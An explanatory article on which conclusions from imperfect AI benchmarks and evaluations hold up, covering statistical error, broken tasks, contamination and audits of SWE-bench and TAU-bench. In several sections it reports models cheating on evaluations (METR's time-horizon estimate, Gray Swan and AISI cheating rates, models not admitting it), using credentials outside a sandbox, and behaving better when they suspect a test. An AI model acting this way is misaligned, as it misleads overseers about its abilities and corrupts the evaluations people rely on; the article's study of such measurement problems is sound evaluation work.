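# Which conclusions from imperfect AI evaluations are robust enough to act on

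## What can an evaluation be used to claim, and what can go wrong?

An evaluation of an AI model is an organised test of what the model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In others, experts probe a model by hand, or researchers watch what happens when people use it at work. Companies evaluate their models during development and before release. Government bodies also run tests, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Regulators have started to rely on the results too. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a survey of about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks.

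Every evaluation has flaws, but people still have to make decisions based on them. Whether a flaw matters depends on what someone wants to conclude and on how the result was produced.

### From attempts to a score

Most of the terms here come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single problem with a success criterion, and each attempt at it is a trial. The model usually works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, so a score measures the model and the scaffold together. A scorer, which may be a program, another model with a written rubric, or a human expert, decides whether the trial succeeded. Ideally it checks the state of the world at the end of the trial and ignores the model's own account, since an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

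Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 64, for an average score of 64%. A different 100 tasks of the same sort would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual way to estimate this variation, the standard error. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from about 55% to 73%. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh tasks and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. With 1,000 tasks, the same score would have an interval of 61% to 67%.

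This arithmetic assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled.

When comparing two models, it helps to subtract their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so this removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Dreadnought and Galleon. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. The confidence intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero, while the interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8, so only Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, is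 hard to explain by chance.

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine repeated trials. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed at least once in three independent trials about 98% of the time, but will succeed in all three only about 42% of the time. Which figure matters depends on the use: a researcher looking for one good idea needs the first, and a company that puts the agent in front of customers needs the second.

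### Seven kinds of claim

People draw at least seven kinds of claim from such numbers.

1. A model can do X. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concerns Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took the network over in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

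2. Model A is better than model B. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This is an ordinal claim, one about order only.

3. A model scores 64%. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Anyone who wants to know how often the robot will fail needs the level itself, and a ranking is no help.

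4. Model A is much better than model B. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% on RoboDojo, less than half of Fable 5.2's figure. A statement about the size of a gap is an interval claim. It needs a scale on which a point means the same thing everywhere, and the step from 30% to 40% may be much easier than the step from 85% to 95%.

5. Progress follows a trend. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models had already run well ahead of that line when Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* appeared.

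6. A model cannot do X. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed on Zero Energy every time. Strictly, that result covers one scaffold, one budget and one amount of elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. AISI describes even the two successful models' results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. Claims that no model can do something may also expire quickly. No model had completed another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

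7. A model is safe enough to release. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Part of the evidence, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), came from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. To get from there to a release, someone has to assume that behaviour in the test carries over to ordinary use, and then has to judge how much risk is acceptable. No score contains that second part.

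### Random, shared and differential error

Random error is the variation that would appear if evaluators ran the test again. A model's output depends partly on chance, and so does the selection of tasks. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Using more tasks and more trials reduces random error. An ordinary confidence interval covers only this kind of error.

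Shared error affects all the compared models alike. Anthropic describes an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench and a type of fault in which the instructions for a task omit where to save a script, but the scorer checks only one location, so an agent can follow the instructions correctly and still fail. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are impossible for this reason, and model A solves 72 of the rest while model B solves 54. The published scores are 72% and 54%, but without the broken tasks they would be 80% and 60%. Both published scores are too low, and the gap between them is 18 points instead of 20, but A is ahead either way.

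Differential error affects some models more than others, or later models more than earlier ones. Suppose two models each solve 70 of 100 logic puzzles, but the scorer accepts answers only in a complicated format, and one model gets the format wrong on ten puzzles it solved. The models will score 70% and 60%, even though they solved the same number of puzzles. This happens in practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately.

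The same kind of error can distort a trend. AISI based its estimate of the 4.7-month doubling time on tests that capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Shah reports that recent models benefit most from a larger allowance, so the cap lowers their scores more than those of older models and makes progress look slower than it is. Safety tests may have the opposite bias and overstate progress. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, comparing it with its predecessors will make it look like a bigger improvement than it is.

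Evaluators cannot always tell in advance whether an error is shared. The missing file location is a shared error only while all models are equally bad at guessing the location the scorer expects. Once a stronger model starts to guess it correctly, the error widens that model's lead.

### When the number is right and the name is wrong

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The score may be accurate, but it is misleading when someone takes it to show that the model has a doctor's expertise, because passing exams is a small part of what doctors do. Ten thousand more exam questions would make the score more precise but would not make it a better measure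 of that expertise.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of the scores, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues cautiously infer that it may measure reasoning. Developers of commercial models often report it as their only bias benchmark, so a reader who sees the score rise may be seeing better reasoning rather than less bias.

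### How common the flaws are

The broadest survey of these problems is the Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues. They searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and met their criteria. 29 expert reviewers then examined these papers.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their material from whatever datasets were readily available. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

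The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and agreement between reviewers was only moderate on the 46 papers that they checked twice. The 16% counts papers that made a check, but an unchecked result can still be right. For example, a thirty-point gap on thousands of independent questions is believable without a significance test. When the gap is small, though, readers of most of these papers cannot tell from the paper's own analysis whether it is noise.

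Official guidance is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) says consistent practices for valid evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, puts the interpretation of results outside its scope.

### What makes a conclusion robust

If nearly every benchmark has a weakness, it makes more sense to judge conclusions one at a time than to throw out the weak benchmarks, which would leave almost no evidence. A conclusion is robust if it stays the same under every plausible correction of the evaluation's known errors. In the example with the ten impossible tasks, "A beats B" is robust to that fault and "A scores 72%" is not, although both come from the same table. Robustness in this sense is therefore a property of individual claims rather than of benchmarks.

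Zero Energy is a real example in which AISI found a mistake in its own set-up. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The mistake does not affect the claim that the models can go from a position inside this network, without login credentials, to administrative control. But it removes the support for the claim that they can do it from outside. That claim may well be true, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The test never supported the broader claim that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, partly because the network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against drawing that conclusion, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies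 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

Even without a mistake, a set of runs can show that a model is able to do a task without showing how often it would succeed. CAISI gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack of 32 steps on a weakly defended network. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack once. That one success is enough to show that Kimi K3 can do it, but ten attempts are nearly useless for estimating how often it would succeed, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

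The answer can also depend on which tasks a claim is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical methods for evaluations, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of the 22 language models in its data may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe, because the second claim has to allow for chance in which questions were chosen. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) recommends that evaluators write down what they are trying to estimate: the measure, the population of tasks, and how data are collected and scores combined. It also shows that the make-up of a benchmark, along dimensions that nobody recorded, can determine which model ranks first. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry,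 a test that is mostly algebra will rank the first model higher, which would mislead a school choosing a model to teach mostly geometry.

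## How can one test whether a known flaw overturns a conclusion?

Anyone who knows of a flaw can recompute the result under different assumptions about it and see whether the conclusion changes. There are five useful ways to do this: resample the tasks, remove the suspect ones, repeat the analysis under every reasonable choice, work out the worst case, or find how severe the flaw would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Resampling deals only with random error, while the other four help with broken tasks, bad scorers and cheating.

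### Resampling the tasks

The usual method is the bootstrap, which Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) apply to benchmark scores in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a computer draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form a 95% confidence interval. To test the claim that model A beats model B, the computer calculates A's score minus B's on each draw. The claim is in doubt if the difference is often zero or below.

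For a simple pass rate, the standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives almost the same answer. Suppose A passes 640 of 1,000 tasks and B passes 600. Their standard errors are 1.52 and 1.55 percentage points, and their confidence intervals run from 61% to 67% and from 57% to 63%. Longjohn and colleagues warn against inferring from the overlap that the models may be equally good. The comparison should use the confidence interval for the difference between the two pass rates.

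The standard error of a difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. If A and B attempted separate random sets of tasks, ρ is zero and the standard error of the 4-point gap is 2.17 points. The interval then runs from −0.3 to 8.3, so chance could explain the gap. Suppose instead that they attempted the same 1,000 tasks, of which both passed 540, A alone passed 100, B alone passed 60, and neither passed 300. The correlation is then 0.66 and the standard error falls to 1.26. The interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5, so the same gap is hard to attribute to chance. With separate sets, each model would need about three times as many tasks for the same precision.

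Pairing the results by task reduces the uncertainty about which model is better, because the 840 tasks on which the models agree add almost nothing to it. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is √(a + b − (a − b)²/n)/n, where n is the total number of tasks, here 1,000, and a and b are the numbers of tasks that only one model passed, here 100 and 60.

In paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). In one of its examples, combining pairing with averaging over repeated trials cut the noise by a factor of about three to six.

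Published standard errors are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% below the true value. In the example, A's lead stops being significant once the true standard error is 1.6 times the calculated one, and if the calculated one is 40% too small, the true one is about 1.7 times as large. Where related items are the cause, as with DROP's shared passages, the remedy is to resample whole groups, such as a question together with all its paraphrases. The same paper also recommends a null test, which compares two samples from one model to see how large a difference appears when the true difference is zero.

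Leaderboards add another problem because they compare many models at once. Six models make 15 pairs, and 45 models make 990. Even if all the models were equally good, some pairs would show a large gap by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Two equally good models would produce a gap like A's less than 0.2% of the time, which is rare enough when there are 15 comparisons (threshold 0.33%) but not when there are 990 (0.005%). Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six openly available models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about pairs of models hold up only after both pairing and this kind of correction.

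One model can be better than another even when the interval for their difference is wide enough to include zero. Longjohn and colleagues invent a case in which model B is truly 2.5 points better than model A on a set of 200 questions and equal to it on two much larger sets. If the three sets count equally, the interval for B's average lead runs from −1.0 to 5.9 points. It includes zero because the small set contributes most of the noise. They correctly find that B is better by using a statistical model that includes prior beliefs about the scores, but the beliefs they chose already put B ahead.

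### Removing suspect tasks

Resampling cannot detect a scorer that rejects correct answers, because the scorer will reject them in every resample. One can instead delete the faulty tasks and check whether the conclusion changes, but this requires first finding them among what may be thousands of tasks.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from the study of school exams to find faulty questions. Models with high overall scores should succeed on a sound question more often than models with low scores, so a question may be faulty if strong models tend to fail it and weak ones tend to pass. The method calculates three statistics of this kind for each question, and human experts then review the most anomalous questions. On nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Some of these faults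 are trivial. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a question with the answer "$5" on which the scorer rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

Small faults in a benchmark can greatly change a ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared after reviewers revised the faulty questions. Strong models now answer nearly all GSM8K problems correctly, so a few faulty questions can determine their order.

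The statistics are only a guide to which questions to inspect. Even in the best case, 16% of the flagged questions had no evident fault, and no single statistic found all the bad ones. The method also assumes that the benchmark measures one ability. A good question that needs a different skill may look anomalous, and deleting it automatically would make the benchmark seem more coherent than it is.

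Models can also do the first reading. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the automatic tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 covered each task. Each task had already received about three hours of human review, but Claude gave 15 of them low ratings. Gabor agreed about ten of those, disagreed about two and could not judge the other three.

If auditors check only the tasks that models failed, they will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. They should decide what counts as a broken task before they see which model gains from deleting the broken ones.

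### Repeating the analysis under every reasonable choice

Sometimes a flaw has no agreed correction, and the analyst has to choose among several. A choice is reasonable if a competent analyst could have defended it before seeing the result. The analyst can run the analysis under each reasonable choice and keep only the conclusions that hold every time.

In June 2026, the AI evaluation group METR had to test this when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for software tasks at a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). The model often exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks disallowed, which METR calls cheating. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

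| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Dropping the row that counts cheating as success does not help much, though someone who wants to know what the model can do honestly might consider that row unreasonable. Leaving the cheating attempts out is defensible, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

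A weak claim does survive: the horizon is at least about five hours, provided that METR caught most of the cheating. No upper limit survives. METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be the right judgement, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers. (Analysts have run similar checks on the trend in time horizons.)

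Analysts also have to choose how to combine benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) pooled published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, then added copies of some benchmarks, which contain no new information. The configurations moved in the ranking by an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight, and by 0.63 places under a method that gives similar benchmarks less weight. A shift of two places among 354 makes little difference to a list of the strongest models, but it could easily change which one comes first.

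### Worst-case bounds

If nobody can say what the right answers to the disputed tasks are, one can calculate the score under the worst and best cases. Suppose a model passes 640 of 1,000 tasks, including 30 of the 50 in dispute, which leaves 610 undisputed passes. If it should have failed all 50 disputed tasks, its true score is 61%. If it should have passed them all, its true score is 66%. In both cases it passes more than half of the tasks, so that conclusion holds. But the range includes 65%, so the evaluation can't show whether the model is better or worse than a rival with that score.

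The gap between the bounds always equals the share of disputed tasks, here 5 points. The bounds leave out random error, which should be added at both ends. Doing so widens the range to between 58% and 69%, which is still above half.

Results for each task can settle cases that the bounds leave open, because they show how many of a model's passes were on disputed tasks, which published totals do not. Suppose the rival's 65% includes passes on 45 of the disputed tasks. Then it passed only 605 of the other 950, five fewer than the model with the lower published score. If it instead passed 30 of the disputed tasks, it is ahead by ten on those 950.

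A worst-case estimate can greatly overstate the effect of a flaw. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, without 16 tasks that do not work reliably on its computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving them out could change a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model passed every other task and failed all 16. For GPT-5 Mini, the actual change was 0.1 points. If a conclusion holds even in the worst case, the disputed tasks need no further investigation. Otherwise, the analyst still has to find out how likely the worst case is.

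### The break-even test

One test is to work out how large an error would have to be to reverse the conclusion. This is useful when nobody knows the size of the error but people have some idea of what size is plausible.

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass honestly, and that two models solve 70% and 60% of the other tasks. If neither cheats, they score 63% and 54% overall, and the ranking is correct. But if the weaker model passes all the broken tasks by cheating and the stronger one passes none, the weaker model scores 64% and ranks first.

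Let b be the share of tasks that are broken, g the stronger model's lead on the sound tasks, and d the share of broken tasks that the weaker model passes by cheating minus the share that the stronger model does. The ranking flips when b × d is greater than (1 − b) × g. With 10% broken tasks and a 10-point lead, d has to exceed 90 points, so the weaker model would have to pass more than 90% of the broken tasks by cheating even if the stronger model passed none that way. Cancelling the same lead takes about 17% broken tasks if d is 50 points, and 50% if d is 10 points. If both models cheat equally often, d is zero and the ranking never flips, however many tasks are broken.

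For published results, it is often easier to count the tasks behind a lead. A lead of 1 point on a 500-task benchmark is five tasks. Errors on five tasks could plausibly all favour the same model, so nobody should rely on such a lead unless someone has audited the benchmark. A lead of 20 points is 100 tasks, and a sceptic would have to explain why so many errors favoured the same model.

### Three audits of agent benchmarks

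Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, gives three examples of well-known benchmark flaws: an agent that does nothing beats OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench; 31% of one system's passes on KernelBench are wrong; and fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified changes 24% of its rankings. These flaws undermine quite different conclusions.

TAU-bench simulates customer service. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but the scorer only checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that always returns an empty reply therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

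One test is to assume that the flaw raised a score as much as it could have. In the airline part of TAU-bench, an agent can gain at most 38 percentage points from impossible tasks, so an agent that scores 80% must have solved at least 42 of every 62 feasible tasks, or 68%. That still supports the claim that it can handle most airline requests of this kind. An agent that scores 35% may have solved no feasible tasks. The flaw also affects agents unequally, because those that give up easily get credit for impossible tasks, while those that try something may lose it. Comparisons among low scorers are therefore almost meaningless. The retail part of TAU-bench is much less affected, since only 6% of its tasks are impossible.

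In KernelBench, models write small programs for graphics chips. The benchmark checks each program on random inputs, but it varies only the numbers, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. A program that works for only one shape can therefore pass and then fail in ordinary use. The 31% figure comes from programs by one system, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. That system can evidently write correct programs, since about 69% of its passes held up, but its published success rate is too high. Whether it still beats a rival depends on how many of the rival's passes are also wrong. One cannot assume that share is 31% too, because a system that tries thousands of variants against the same test has more chances to find one that passes without being correct.

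Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven with badly designed tasks and seven with scorers that could misjudge success. Some errors lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, partly on live websites. Some of these sites have changed since its release, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section no longer work. This lowered the best open-source agent's score in that section by 28 points. As websites keep changing, later models may face more broken tasks than earlier ones, which would make progress look slower than it is.

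Running an agent that does nothing takes almost no effort and would have exposed the fault in TAU-bench before release. Running a reference solution that should pass every task can similarly reveal tests that are too strict.

### SWE-bench Verified

The third of Kang's figures concerns SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the most widely used test of AI programming. Each task is a real problem from an open-source Python project. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. A group of 93 software developers helped select the 500 tasks.

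The 24% comes from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to write additional tests, repaired the software that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong solutions that the benchmark had accepted. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, but scores fell by at most 1.6 points and no agent moved more than two places. The top two agents, originally 0.8 points apart, ended up tied at 53.6% because seven of the leader's solutions were wrong and only three of the runner-up's. Every pair that swapped places had started within 0.6 points, or three tasks, of each other. So the correction overturned narrow leads but left the broad order of the agents intact.

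A more serious case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped to create. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation, such as a function name not given in the task. Other tests checked for features that the task did not specify.

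The two audits found opposite errors because they selected tasks differently. Yu and colleagues could check only tasks that some agent had passed, so they found tests that were too lenient. OpenAI picked tasks that a good model tended to fail, so it found tests that were too strict. Neither audit gives the total number of faulty tasks.

If strict tests were the only problem, the error would mostly be shared, because they would hold every model's score below about 84% and leave the order intact. But OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning used information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the task does not ask for. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite details of some tasks. Contamination makes the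 error differential, since a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that a more skilful model without that memory will fail.

The best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 6 points. The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, so by the break-even test, leaked knowledge could account for the whole gain unless earlier models had solved many of the same tasks. OpenAI concludes that recent improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming.

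The rise over a longer period is harder to attribute to the benchmark's flaws. In December 2024 the leading agent scored 55%. Counting all 82 faulty tasks as undeserved passes lowers the 80.9% to 64.5%. Contamination would have to account for almost 50 further tasks to erase the rest of the gain. That is possible, since the models had also seen at least some of the sound tasks, and OpenAI doesn't say how many. So the claim of large progress since 2024 is firmer than the claim of progress in late 2025, but someone who wants to be sure of it should look at other evidence too.

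OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, without naming a replacement. Vaughan (2026), in *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis*, reports that an automated review had flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by five engineers had flagged 249. If the engineers are right, the worst-case lower and upper bounds on a score are 34 percentage points apart.

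### Cheating as a differential error

Cheating is the clearest example of an error that can reverse a comparison, because models differ so much in how often they cheat. This is partly due to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving tasks. NIST notes that the model may learn unintended ways to earn the reward. If it does the same in an evaluation, it will score well wherever the benchmark has loopholes.

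In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by three other OpenAI models and then by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

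With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could come from a single scenario. A rate of 62.8% requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios. It is safe to conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in situations like these, but much less safe to rank the models with the lowest rates. The rates also depend on the test. Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

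AISI found much smaller differences. It used a language model to search the records of its cybersecurity evaluations for actions outside the rules, and every model it examined had attempted some. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the search may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. At this sample size, chance could easily explain the gap between the first two. More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests, so cheating does not necessarily exaggerate progress between generations.

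These two sets of rates affect a ranking very differently. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that models pass broken tasks by cheating as often as they cheated in these tests. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by 62 points, so a benchmark with 14% broken tasks would be enough to cancel a true 10-point lead. Several of the audited benchmarks have at least that share of broken tasks. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by 5 points, so two thirds of the tasks would have to be broken to cancel the same lead.

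To correct for cheating, evaluators first have to detect it, and asking the model is not enough. The models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated its published figures. If evaluators count each detected case as a failure, they may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while the cases they miss inflate scores.

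## Are rankings and averages more reliable than single scores?

Rankings and averages are usually more reliable than single scores. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For years, researchers compared image-recognition models by how many of the same 50,000 test photographs they assigned to the correct one of 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran more than 60 existing models on them. Accuracies fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed, and most of the swaps were between models that had nearly tied on the old test.

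The new photographs were slightly harder, which lowered every model's score by a similar amount and left the gaps between models almost unchanged. The scores also depended on how the photographs were selected, a detail few people would think to report. Recht and colleagues had asked workers whether each photograph matched its label. When they kept only the photographs that workers agreed on most, the models scored slightly higher than on the original test. The models' ranking changed little under any of these selection choices.

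The error did not cancel completely, because better models tended to lose a little less. Each extra point on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one, so the old scores slightly understated the gaps between models. But the models ranged from under 60% to over 80%, and a three-point difference in how far scores fall cannot change the order of models that are ten points apart.

Comparisons of AI agents are harder to rely on, because the leading models are often close together and each runs through a scaffold, which may suit some models better than others.

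### Where the variation in agent scores comes from

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) covers 22 agent benchmarks with 30,859 recorded attempts. Almost all of the attempts come from nine benchmarks on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting of a model separately. The other 13 benchmarks come from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks that the researchers used to check one result.

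The method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. A pupil's mark for an essay depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and on combinations of these. For example, an examiner may be harsh on one pupil's style. The theory estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. For agents, the model corresponds to the pupil, the task to the question, and the scaffold roughly to the examiner.

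In the pooled data from the nine benchmarks, lasting differences between models explain only about 3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. Differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks explain about 60%. A single success or failure is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better, and ranking models requires averaging over many attempts.

How far to trust the ranking depends on its reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects the differences one wants to measure. For ranking models on one benchmark, the formula is

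reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(t·s))

where t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds, and each V is a variance:

- V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. It is the quantity of interest, or signal.
- V_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks they find easy. It would be large if one model were good at databases and another at web pages.
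- V_MS measures how much models differ in which scaffolds suit them.
- V_E is everything left over, including luck in individual attempts.

The formula includes V_MT and V_MS because they are differential errors. It omits task difficulty and the general quality of the scaffold, which are shared errors if all the models take the same test.

Adding tasks shrinks V_MT/t and V_E/(t·s) but doesn't change V_MS/s. Suppose V_M, V_MT and V_MS are all 1 and V_E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 0.48. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises it only to 0.50, while running the original 50 tasks with four scaffolds raises it to 0.78.

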